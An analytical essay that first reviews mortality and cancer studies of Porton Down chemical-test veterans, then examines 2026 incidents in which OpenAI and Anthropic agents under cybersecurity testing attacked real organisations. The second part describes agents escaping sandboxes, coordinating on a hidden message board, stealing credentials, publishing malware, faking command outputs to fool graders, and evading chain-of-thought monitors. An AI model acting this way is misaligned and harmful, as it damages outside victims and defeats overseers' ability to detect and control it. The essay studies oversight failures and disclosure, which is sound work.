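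For a fairer comparison, the team paired each volunteer with the man whose service number came just before or just after his, alternating between the two. Men with neighbouring numbers had usually joined at about the same time and place. If the file was missing, the researchers tried the number on the other side, and over 95 per cent of the comparison men were immediate neighbours. The team also started counting years from the same point in both men's service. If a volunteer went to Porton Down 14 months after he enlisted, the researchers counted his neighbour's years from 14 months after the neighbour enlisted.

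The two groups were alike in age, rank and birthplace, but the volunteers served longer. About 28 per cent of the volunteers served for ten years or more, compared with 18 per cent of the comparison group, and 2 per cent left within two years, compared with 16 per cent. Part of this gap was unavoidable, since a man who left after six months could be in the comparison group but could not go to Porton Down in his second year. If many of the men who left early did so because of ill health, the comparison group would look sicker than it should, which would hide harm among the volunteers. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only the men who had served at least two years, and the result hardly changed.

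### Deaths and cancers to 2004

By the end of 2004, 7,306 of 18,276 volunteers had died, as had 6,900 of 17,600 comparison men. After adjusting for age and calendar period, Venables and colleagues found that the volunteers' death rate was 6 per cent higher, a rate ratio of 1.06. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 1.03 to 1.10. The whole range is above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the interval doesn't account for differences between the two groups that might have gone unrecorded, such as smoking.

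Some of the extra deaths happened abroad, where the volunteers' death rate was 26 per cent higher. Men who stay longer in the forces get more foreign postings, so the higher rate abroad may have had nothing to do with the tests. Foreign postings cannot be the whole explanation, because the volunteers' death rate within Britain was also 6 per cent higher.

If the chemicals were to blame, the men with the largest doses should have fared worst, but the team found no such pattern. Sulphur mustard causes lung cancer in people who work with it for months or years. The volunteers were exposed for days, often in protective clothing, and those with the highest recorded skin doses died of lung cancer at almost exactly the same rate as men who had never been to Porton Down.

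Carpenter, Linsell and colleagues found a rate ratio of 1.00 for cancer overall in *Cancer morbidity in British military veterans included in chemical warfare agent experiments*, published alongside the study of deaths. They counted non-fatal as well as fatal cancers, but only from 1971, when national registration began, which leaves out the first 18 years after a test in 1953.

The long-term health studies examined so many chemicals and cancers that a few alarming results were bound to appear by chance. Men tested with CS, a tear gas, had about twice the expected rate of cancer of the oesophagus, but this was based on ten cases.

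### The men who went in the early 1960s

The King's College team followed 18,133 volunteers and 17,591 comparison men for a median of 48 years. *Mortality and cancer incidence in UK military veterans involved in human experiments* (2023) reports the same 6 per cent excess of deaths (confidence interval 3 to 9 per cent) and again no difference in cancer overall. The new finding was that the 1,175 men who attended between 1960 and 1964 had a death rate 34 per cent higher than that of comparison men (confidence interval 19 to 50 per cent). They died more often of cancer and heart disease, and the difference appeared only after about 25 years.

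This is the most worrying result in the project, and nobody has explained it. The excess deaths were not confined to one year or, as far as the researchers could tell, to one chemical. For most of the chemicals common in the period, the men exposed had higher death rates, but many had been exposed to several, so the researchers could not separate the effects. The forces may also have recruited a different sort of volunteer in those years.

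The researchers say the first phase missed the excess because the excess took about two decades to appear. This doesn't fully explain the miss, since by 2004 these men had been out of the chamber for at least 40 years. A simpler reason may be that the 2009 paper on deaths did not break down its results by when men had attended.

### Sarin and the hazard ratio

*Sarin exposure, mortality and cancer incidence in UK military veterans* (Archer, Keegan and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,975 men tested with sarin with 2,919 who had never been to Porton Down. Over a median follow-up of 52 years, the raw death rate was 10.8 per 1,000 person-years in the sarin group and 10.7 in the comparison group, a difference of about 1 per cent. A person-year is one man followed for one year.

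The raw death rates understate the difference between the groups because the comparison men were slightly older, which raised their death rate. About 11.5 per cent of them were 25 or over at the start of follow-up, against 8.9 per cent of the sarin group. The researchers used a statistical model to compare men of similar age, birth year and service background, and found a hazard ratio of 1.08, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.16.

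A hazard is the death rate at a given moment among people still alive, and the hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by the other's. If 100 comparison men die in a year, a ratio of 1.08 means that about 108 die among the same number of similar men exposed to sarin. It does not mean that sarin killed 8 per cent of the men. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so the sarin group was dying at the rate of men ten or eleven months older.

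The excess was larger in some parts of the group:

| Men tested with sarin | Hazard ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| One test | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.14 |
| Two or more tests | 1.25 | 1.04 to 1.49 |
| Lower dose in the chamber | 1.04 | 0.95 to 1.13 |
| Higher dose in the chamber | 1.15 | 1.02 to 1.30 |
| No physical protection | 1.11 | 1.03 to 1.20 |
| Physical protection | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.12 |

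The pattern of more deaths among men who had more sarin fits a real effect, but only about 200 men had two or more tests, and the intervals overlap. The dose figure for the "higher" group also describes the air in the chamber better than the sarin that reached a man's blood. That group begins at a dose of 15, and Keegan and colleagues found that above this level all the men had some protection, except in 22 tests where they took a single breath.

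### Why the researchers do not blame sarin

Archer and colleagues write that they cannot attribute the deaths to sarin, partly because the effect is small. An 8 per cent difference could easily arise if the groups differed in some unrecorded habit. In the 2023 study, the researchers calculated that a factor about 25 per cent more common among the volunteers, which raised the death rate by 25 per cent, could explain the whole 6 per cent excess among all volunteers. Smoking raises the death rate by much more than that, and the researchers had no data on who smoked.

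In the sarin study, however, 237 exposed men and 240 others died of diseases that smoking commonly causes. This is some indirect evidence that the exposed men did not smoke much more than the others.

Drinking is harder to rule out. Alcohol-related diseases killed 33 of the exposed men and 13 of the others, a hazard ratio of 2.66. That difference of 20 deaths is larger than the difference of 15 in deaths from all causes. More of the exposed men also died of digestive disease, but these were probably often the same men, because alcoholic liver disease falls into both categories.

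The researchers suggest that the men may have drunk more because the tests harmed them psychologically, as American mustard gas trials seem to have harmed some participants, or because sarin affected the nervous system directly. Another possible explanation they give is longer army service, since 29 per cent of the tested men served ten years or more, against 20 per cent of the others, and going to war is linked to heavy drinking. The model adjusted for the years a man served before his test, but not for those he served afterwards. If the tests led men to drink heavily, Porton Down would share responsibility for these deaths even if no chemical caused them directly.

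About a third of the sarin group had also been tested with sulphur mustard, but the hazard ratio was still 1.08 among the 1,430 men in the group who had no other potentially harmful exposure.

The study also looked at more than 40 causes of death and types of cancer, many of them overlapping. By the usual standard, about one comparison in 20 looks significant by chance, so a couple of false alarms were likely. The exposed men had 18 per cent fewer non-melanoma skin cancers, which is probably one such false alarm, since sarin is not thought to prevent skin cancer. Overall cancer was no higher, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. The researchers found more cancer among men exposed only to sarin, without physical protection, but they chose to look at deaths in that subgroup after seeing their first results, and they call for new studies to test the finding.

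The best candidate for a physical effect is a group of circulatory diseases that excludes strokes and the most common form of heart disease. These diseases killed 108 exposed men and 85 unexposed men, a ratio of 1.41. Mice given low doses of sarin develop heart damage, and some survivors of the sarin attacks in Japan in the 1990s had abnormal heart traces, which had returned to normal five years later.

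One bias probably makes the study understate any harm. Staff sometimes chose men for sarin trials based on medical checks, and they may have picked the healthier ones.

### What a ratio cannot say about one man

If sarin caused the whole 8 per cent excess, it caused about 120 of the 1,598 deaths in the exposed group, but nothing in the data would show which ones. The chance that sarin caused any particular death would be about 7 per cent, far below the more than 50 per cent that a civil claimant has to show. The veterans who settled in 2008 would probably have gained little in court from waiting for the results.

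An average can also obscure severe harm to a few men. A ratio of 1.08 could mean a slightly higher risk for everyone, or a doubled risk for one man in 12 and no added risk for the rest. The 2023 study concludes that the "large majority" of participants are unlikely to have come to harm, which is consistent with either.

It also measured only deaths and cancers. A man who was breathless or depressed for 40 years and then died at an ordinary age would count as unharmed. In *Symptoms, ill-health and quality of life in a support group* (Allender, Maconochie and colleagues, 2006), members of a veterans' group reported a poorer quality of life than the general population. A support group probably attracts ill men, so this does not show that the tests harmed them, but the registers of deaths and cancers could not have recorded their complaints.

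### If Porton Down had followed the men from the start

Porton Down could easily have settled many of these questions. Its staff decided who received which chemical, so they could have randomly assigned men to sarin or a harmless substance. With enough men, smokers and heavy drinkers would have been evenly spread between the two groups, and researchers 50 years later would not have needed to find a comparison group among men with neighbouring files. A yearly questionnaire would have covered smoking, drinking, non-fatal illnesses and the cancers that appeared before 1971.

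Even good records would not have shown a small rise in deaths quickly. By a standard calculation, a study comparing two equal groups needs about 5,300 deaths in total to have a four in five chance of detecting an 8 per cent difference in death rates. The sarin study had 3,181 deaths after half a century, and Porton Down's 1973 survey compared two groups of 37 men.

The larger excess of deaths among volunteers from the early 1960s would have been easier to detect. Their death rates began to diverge from the comparison group's in the late 1980s, though it might have taken another decade to be sure. When ministers told Parliament in 1995 that there was no evidence of harm to volunteers, a count of deaths would probably already have shown a difference.

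At least 57 per cent of the volunteers had died by the end of 2019, and the researchers cannot ask the survivors about their health because they hold no current addresses. In 2022 Archer and colleagues reported that they were seeking funding to link the volunteers to hospital and mental health records. KCMHR, the military health research centre at King's College London, hopes that this will reveal illnesses such as depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

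## OpenAI's tests and the break-in at Hugging Face

Staff at Porton Down lost sight of the volunteers once the men went back to their units, so an illness could go unnoticed for decades. In OpenAI's case, the victim noticed the harm first. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut the intruder off on 13 July, two days after the break-in began, and published a notice on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own test was responsible.

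The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts on its commercial products. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it now sells. The agents got out of the sandbox through flaws in Artifactory, a program OpenAI had given them for installing software. They also used it as a message board to share what they had found.

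### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account of who knew what. Agents left their first request for help on Artifactory on 12 May, while OpenAI was training a new model, and on 26 May they used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and agents going online against the rules. OpenAI has not publicly said which team this was, whom it told or what it did next.

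Outsiders were already affected by then. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found exposed on the internet. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for browsing the web. OpenAI found no link between this and the July break-in, and the account holders may have lost nothing. But the details became public only on 26 August, and OpenAI has not published when it found out.

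The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network for open connections. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory to pass messages to each other and to get into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the evening before, but nobody at OpenAI found out until 5 July.

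OpenAI has not explained the advice. A likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking during the test may have looked like normal test activity. That would explain why the staff were calm about the scanning, but not why they were calm about the message board, since OpenAI meant the agents to work alone.

### Two days to patch and restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Staff investigating the next day found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that let the agents run commands. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the route the agents had used. On 6 July they told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

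Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board.

Porton Down reacted similarly to a warning in 1953, when its scientists responded to John Patrick Kelly's coma by cutting the dose and carrying on, nine days before Ronald Maddison died. OpenAI closed the hole it had found and restarted its tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. In both cases the staff fixed the fault they could see without asking whether the next test might go wrong in another way. OpenAI had the weaker excuse in one respect, because it knew its agents' task was to find new holes.

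### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They copied four private code repositories and collected passwords for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the notice of 16 July, advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact any partner or customer whose data was affected. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model. It had first tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it switched to a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

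On 17 July, while its agents were still running, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, where agents went on to read 956 stored passwords and keys and take administrator control of a group of machines.

While clearing up on 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, and that it had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible.

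Counting from 11 July, the detection delay was nine days. The notice delay was less than a day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after it knew. Those last two delays are very short by the standards of the Porton Down cases. Detecting the break-in within nine days depended partly on luck. According to OpenAI, the alert was set off by the agents' attack on its own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of their role only when somebody at Hugging Face recognised the address.

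### Five weeks of successive accounts

The first post, OpenAI (2026), was headlined "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline left out whose models had caused the incident, though OpenAI admitted in the first paragraph that they were its own. The post also invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

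OpenAI also wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", without giving a date. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but many readers must have thought it meant that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, Reuters then reported that OpenAI had taken several days to connect its agents to the break-in. OpenAI replied that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies", which it did not identify, but OpenAI's August report confirmed the delay.

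At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the break-in, and the next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He asked OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The incident led Anthropic to search its own test records.

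OpenAI added to its post on 28 and 29 July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and published its technical report three weeks after that. The dates show which facts came out first:

| What had happened | When OpenAI staff knew | When OpenAI published it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| Agents used accounts on four other services | from 20 July | 28 July | up to 8 days |
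| Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 5 August | 17 days |
| Agents took administrator control of Artifactory | 5 July | 5 August | 31 days |
| Staff let the test continue after an alert | 27 June | 26 August | 60 days |
| Staff saw the message board and forbidden internet access | late May | 26 August | about 3 months |

The public learned what the agents had done within about a month of staff learning of it, but it took two to three months to learn what staff had seen and decided beforehand. Some of this delay is natural, since an investigation starts with the damage and works backwards. But OpenAI did not need forensic experts to learn what its own on-call staff had advised on 27 June, and the first post would have read very differently if it had included that advice.

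OpenAI's account changed in two other ways. In July it described the main model responsible as a "pre-release model", then corrected this a week later to a research prototype that it had never intended to release. In the same update it wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That was accurate, but in August OpenAI added that a relative of its next model, Astra, had broken into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI stressed that the two models had different final training. Readers in July who were wondering whether the next product might do something similar would still have wanted to know about that break-in.

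In September, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its early accounts were narrow because it had at first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue". It now attributes the intrusion to models resorting to improper methods on hard tasks. Its first post had already mentioned the models' extreme efforts to solve the test, so the main change was in emphasis.

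### Others whose accounts the agents used

OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other tests. Its August report describes two victims besides Hugging Face. One was a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, who had left an application open to anyone on the internet. The agents took it over on 9 July and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The other was a user of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", whose account the agents used to store files and stolen passwords. These two victims match two of the four accounts. OpenAI said in July that the agents had only read the other two accounts, and its August report adds nothing about them.

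The agents also took private data from some Hugging Face users. They downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account, and one GPT-5.6 agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI did not report how long those rows stayed public or whether anyone had told their owner.

In July OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners directly". This is a sensible first step, because a service's owner is easy to reach and can lock an account at once. But the person harmed is the account holder, who then depends on the service to pass the message on. Thomas Roche was in a similar position in 1989, when Porton Down sent his test results to his doctor. He did not see the letter for nearly five years.

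### What the leaders of the response did not know

OpenAI attributed the missed warnings to information not reaching the right people. It wrote in its report that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 July. The report also said that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter post published the same day as the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that they "should have".

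The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that on several occasions an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and had decided not to interfere, halt the work or report it to their superiors. He is right that staff made a decision about the 27 June activity, because OpenAI itself recorded the advice to let the test continue. His claim goes a little beyond the evidence for late May. OpenAI wrote only that a team had observed the activity, so the team may have considered whether to act, reported it to someone who ignored it, or simply moved on.

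The explanation is believable, but it doesn't excuse much. The leaders may well not have known about the message board, but the staff who answered the alert of 27 June had known about it for eight days, and OpenAI was responsible for making sure the news reached its leaders. The leaders also knew enough without it, because by the evening of 5 July they had evidence that agents under test had seized administrator control of a shared system. The tests were running again on 7 July.

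OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. The monitors could have helped, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. It now claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. They would probably give less warning of the next accident, because OpenAI tuned them on the behaviour it found in this one. Somebody also has to act on an alert, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

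### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

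The extra visits improved the work. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. An earlier report, in early August, would have been based on less than a quarter of these records.

METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent ran on the internal-only model. According to METR, the agents believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had got each answer honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. OpenAI's first post had said that the agents were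 after the test's solutions, but METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board.

The two reports seem to disagree about whether the agents tampered with records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the output of a command. These fakes were small trials and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent had altered a log after it was recorded. This matters for disclosure because a developer learns about harm in its tests largely by reading such logs.

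It also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words. The AI it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's misleadingly labelled change to Hugging Face's code was malicious.

OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May, and nearly all the records date from 7 July or later. The investigation also did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It cut details of how the main model was trained and used, and allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning directly.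 METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

METR also wrote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and the law to require it after serious incidents.

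The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but the seven questions METR had agreed to answer covered the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test itself, not what employees saw or decided. OpenAI is therefore the only source for its explanation that the warnings never reached its leaders.

### What OpenAI has not published

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, the instructions that its researchers gave the agents. The report also contains no computer code, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its own systems in July. It quotes only one real message from the agents, the request of 12 May for a missing file. METR confirmed that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, and OpenAI's shorter post includes some of the agents'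 messages and passages of reasoning.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because code for an attack can help the next attacker and naming Organization 1 might embarrass a company whose user was a victim. But these reasons don't apply to the most useful missing information. OpenAI could explain, without naming anyone, why the on-call staff let the test continue and what, if anything, the team that saw the message board in May did about it. OpenAI wrote that its August report was about technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

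Besides asking for OpenAI's records, Delangue wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what it then did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Officials may get more of the missing information first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that week.

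### New rules for raising the alarm

OpenAI promised several changes to how staff pass on warnings and stop tests:

- Monitors will read the chain of thought in all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of picking up worrying activity, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour.
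- Staff who receive such a page should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- OpenAI is building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once, and to shut a test down if nobody answers the page.
- A new procedure will set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart.

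The rule about pausing is the most important because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the test running, and the alert was clearly real. The rule would also have helped on 19 July. The alert came just after noon GMT, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The agents read the 956 passwords and keys during that time, at 14:43. Even if staff had taken the full half hour to receive the page and another half hour to check it, they would have paused the tests by about 13:00.

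This assumes that both alerts would have counted as serious, but OpenAI is still defining its severity levels. Both alerts also came from ordinary security software, while OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors.

The new procedure also covers who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". OpenAI has set no time limit for those notifications or for telling the public.

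## Anthropic's late discoveries in its own test records

OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing when they attacked its own systems. Anthropic had no similar warning and learned what its models had done by rereading old test records. It began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. By the next day it knew that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, the first in April. It later found a fourth break-in, from January, and at the end of September it discovered that a model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic published each incident within weeks of finding it, but the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

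### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

Irregular, an outside firm, built the cybersecurity tests in which the break-ins happened. In these "capture the flag" exercises, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking in its commercial models for the tests.

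In one test, the made-up company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, taking passwords and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model recognised at some point that the company was real but carried on.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install software that did not exist. It wrote a malicious program under the same name and published it on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One was a scanner at a security company, and Claude used passwords from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.

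An internal-only model carried out the third break-in. It could not reach its intended target either, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application through well-known weaknesses. It stopped when it identified the machine it had entered as unrelated to the exercise.

In the 1990s Porton Down's chief executive took comfort that no service doctor had ever asked about a former volunteer's illness. Anthropic had received no complaints either, even though its models had been inside three organisations' systems. It managed to reach two of the three before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

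### One day to find them

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had identified the three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On Monday 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the organisations, and on Thursday 30 July it published its post. The notice delay was three days, including a weekend, and the publication delay was six. The organisations it reached had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret, and it deserves some credit for disclosing them.

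Anthropic took about three months to detect the April incident, which is hard to excuse when the search took a day. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards, using automated tools. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents took up six of 141,006 runs, so even a random sample of one run in ten would have had slightly less than an even chance of including any of them.

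Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model, so staff monitoring the runs live would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring, or a careful check of the internet connections before the tests began, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

In July Anthropic listed its "proactive review" among the differences between its case and OpenAI's. "Proactive" slightly overstates Anthropic's initiative, since the company wrote in the same post that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

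### A fourth break-in, from January

Anthropic planned to let METR, the organisation that had examined the Hugging Face break-in, review its incidents too. While gathering records for METR in August, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. These runs included the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after failing to find a way to abort its task.

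Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) disclosed the incident. According to the assessment, the July search had relied on an AI agent because there were so many records and Anthropic wanted to publish quickly. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same firm, so the mistake about internet access had either lasted for months or happened more than once.

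Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else "of similar or worse severity".

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not missed another break-in on the same scale, but it depends on Claude's judgement of what another Claude model had done. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was happening. The September search caught the incident despite those statements, though by then staff knew what to look for.

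The September report also made two of the original incidents look worse. In July, Anthropic had said that Opus 4.7 took passwords and got into a database. It now disclosed that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account had left out the deletion, which was probably what the affected company most needed to know about. Mythos 5 had published three versions of its malicious program without being stopped, and was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

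By 9 September Anthropic had notified "all affected parties". In July it had counted three affected organisations, although 15 systems had run the malicious program. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software in closed environments to check it for such threats, so most of them probably came to no harm.

### From an operational failure to "recklessness"

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. Anthropic argued that Claude had been told it was offline, so it could reasonably take real websites for part of the simulation. It based this largely on the chain of thought, in which the models kept writing that the systems around them were simulated.

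Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident that could not be blamed on a mistaken internet connection, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

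On 31 August Anthropic added two alignment problems to the operational one in its account. These were "motivated reasoning" and recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September it changed "motivated reasoning" to biased reasoning and withdrew the July claim, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

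In one of the September report's experiments on Mythos 5, researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of cases. It could evidently tell a real system from a simulated one, but mostly failed to do so while working on the task.

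The researchers also reran the model from chosen points in the record with altered evidence. When they added signs that the internet was real, just before the model decided to publish the malicious program, the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. The share in which it then acted outside its sandbox stayed at around 45 per cent. The model stopped publishing the program by the original route only when told outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of reruns.

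These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake. If the model had carried on only because it thought nothing was real, evidence that changed its mind should also have changed its behaviour. But a rerun differs from the original because it starts in the middle of a record in which the model is already misbehaving, and the model may continue in the same direction. The researchers found such an effect when they reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. It stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before it acted, but only 40 per cent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

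The reruns also weakened the one reassuring part of the July account. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest, internal-only model stopped when it identified its target as real, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. In most of the reruns, that model went on attacking, so its earlier stop may have been luck.

OpenAI's account also shifted over the same weeks, from a security problem towards the behaviour of its models. Anthropic's change was larger because it had openly leaned towards the security explanation. The change made little difference to the organisations its models attacked, which had to repair the same damage either way. It matters more to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic can close an internet connection in an afternoon, but it sells some of these models, so a problem with their behaviour could affect the people who use them. Anthropic thinks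 such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, and that its commercial safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents.

### Greg Casar's questions

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a group of members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions and a request for the test records. Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and gave the company until 15 September to answer in full.

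His main complaint was that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment, or whether it had told anyone affected. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the network logs. This was a natural question because OpenAI had by then admitted that one of its teams saw forbidden behaviour in May. If somebody had noticed in April, the three-month delay would have been a failure to pass on a warning rather than a failure to detect the activity.

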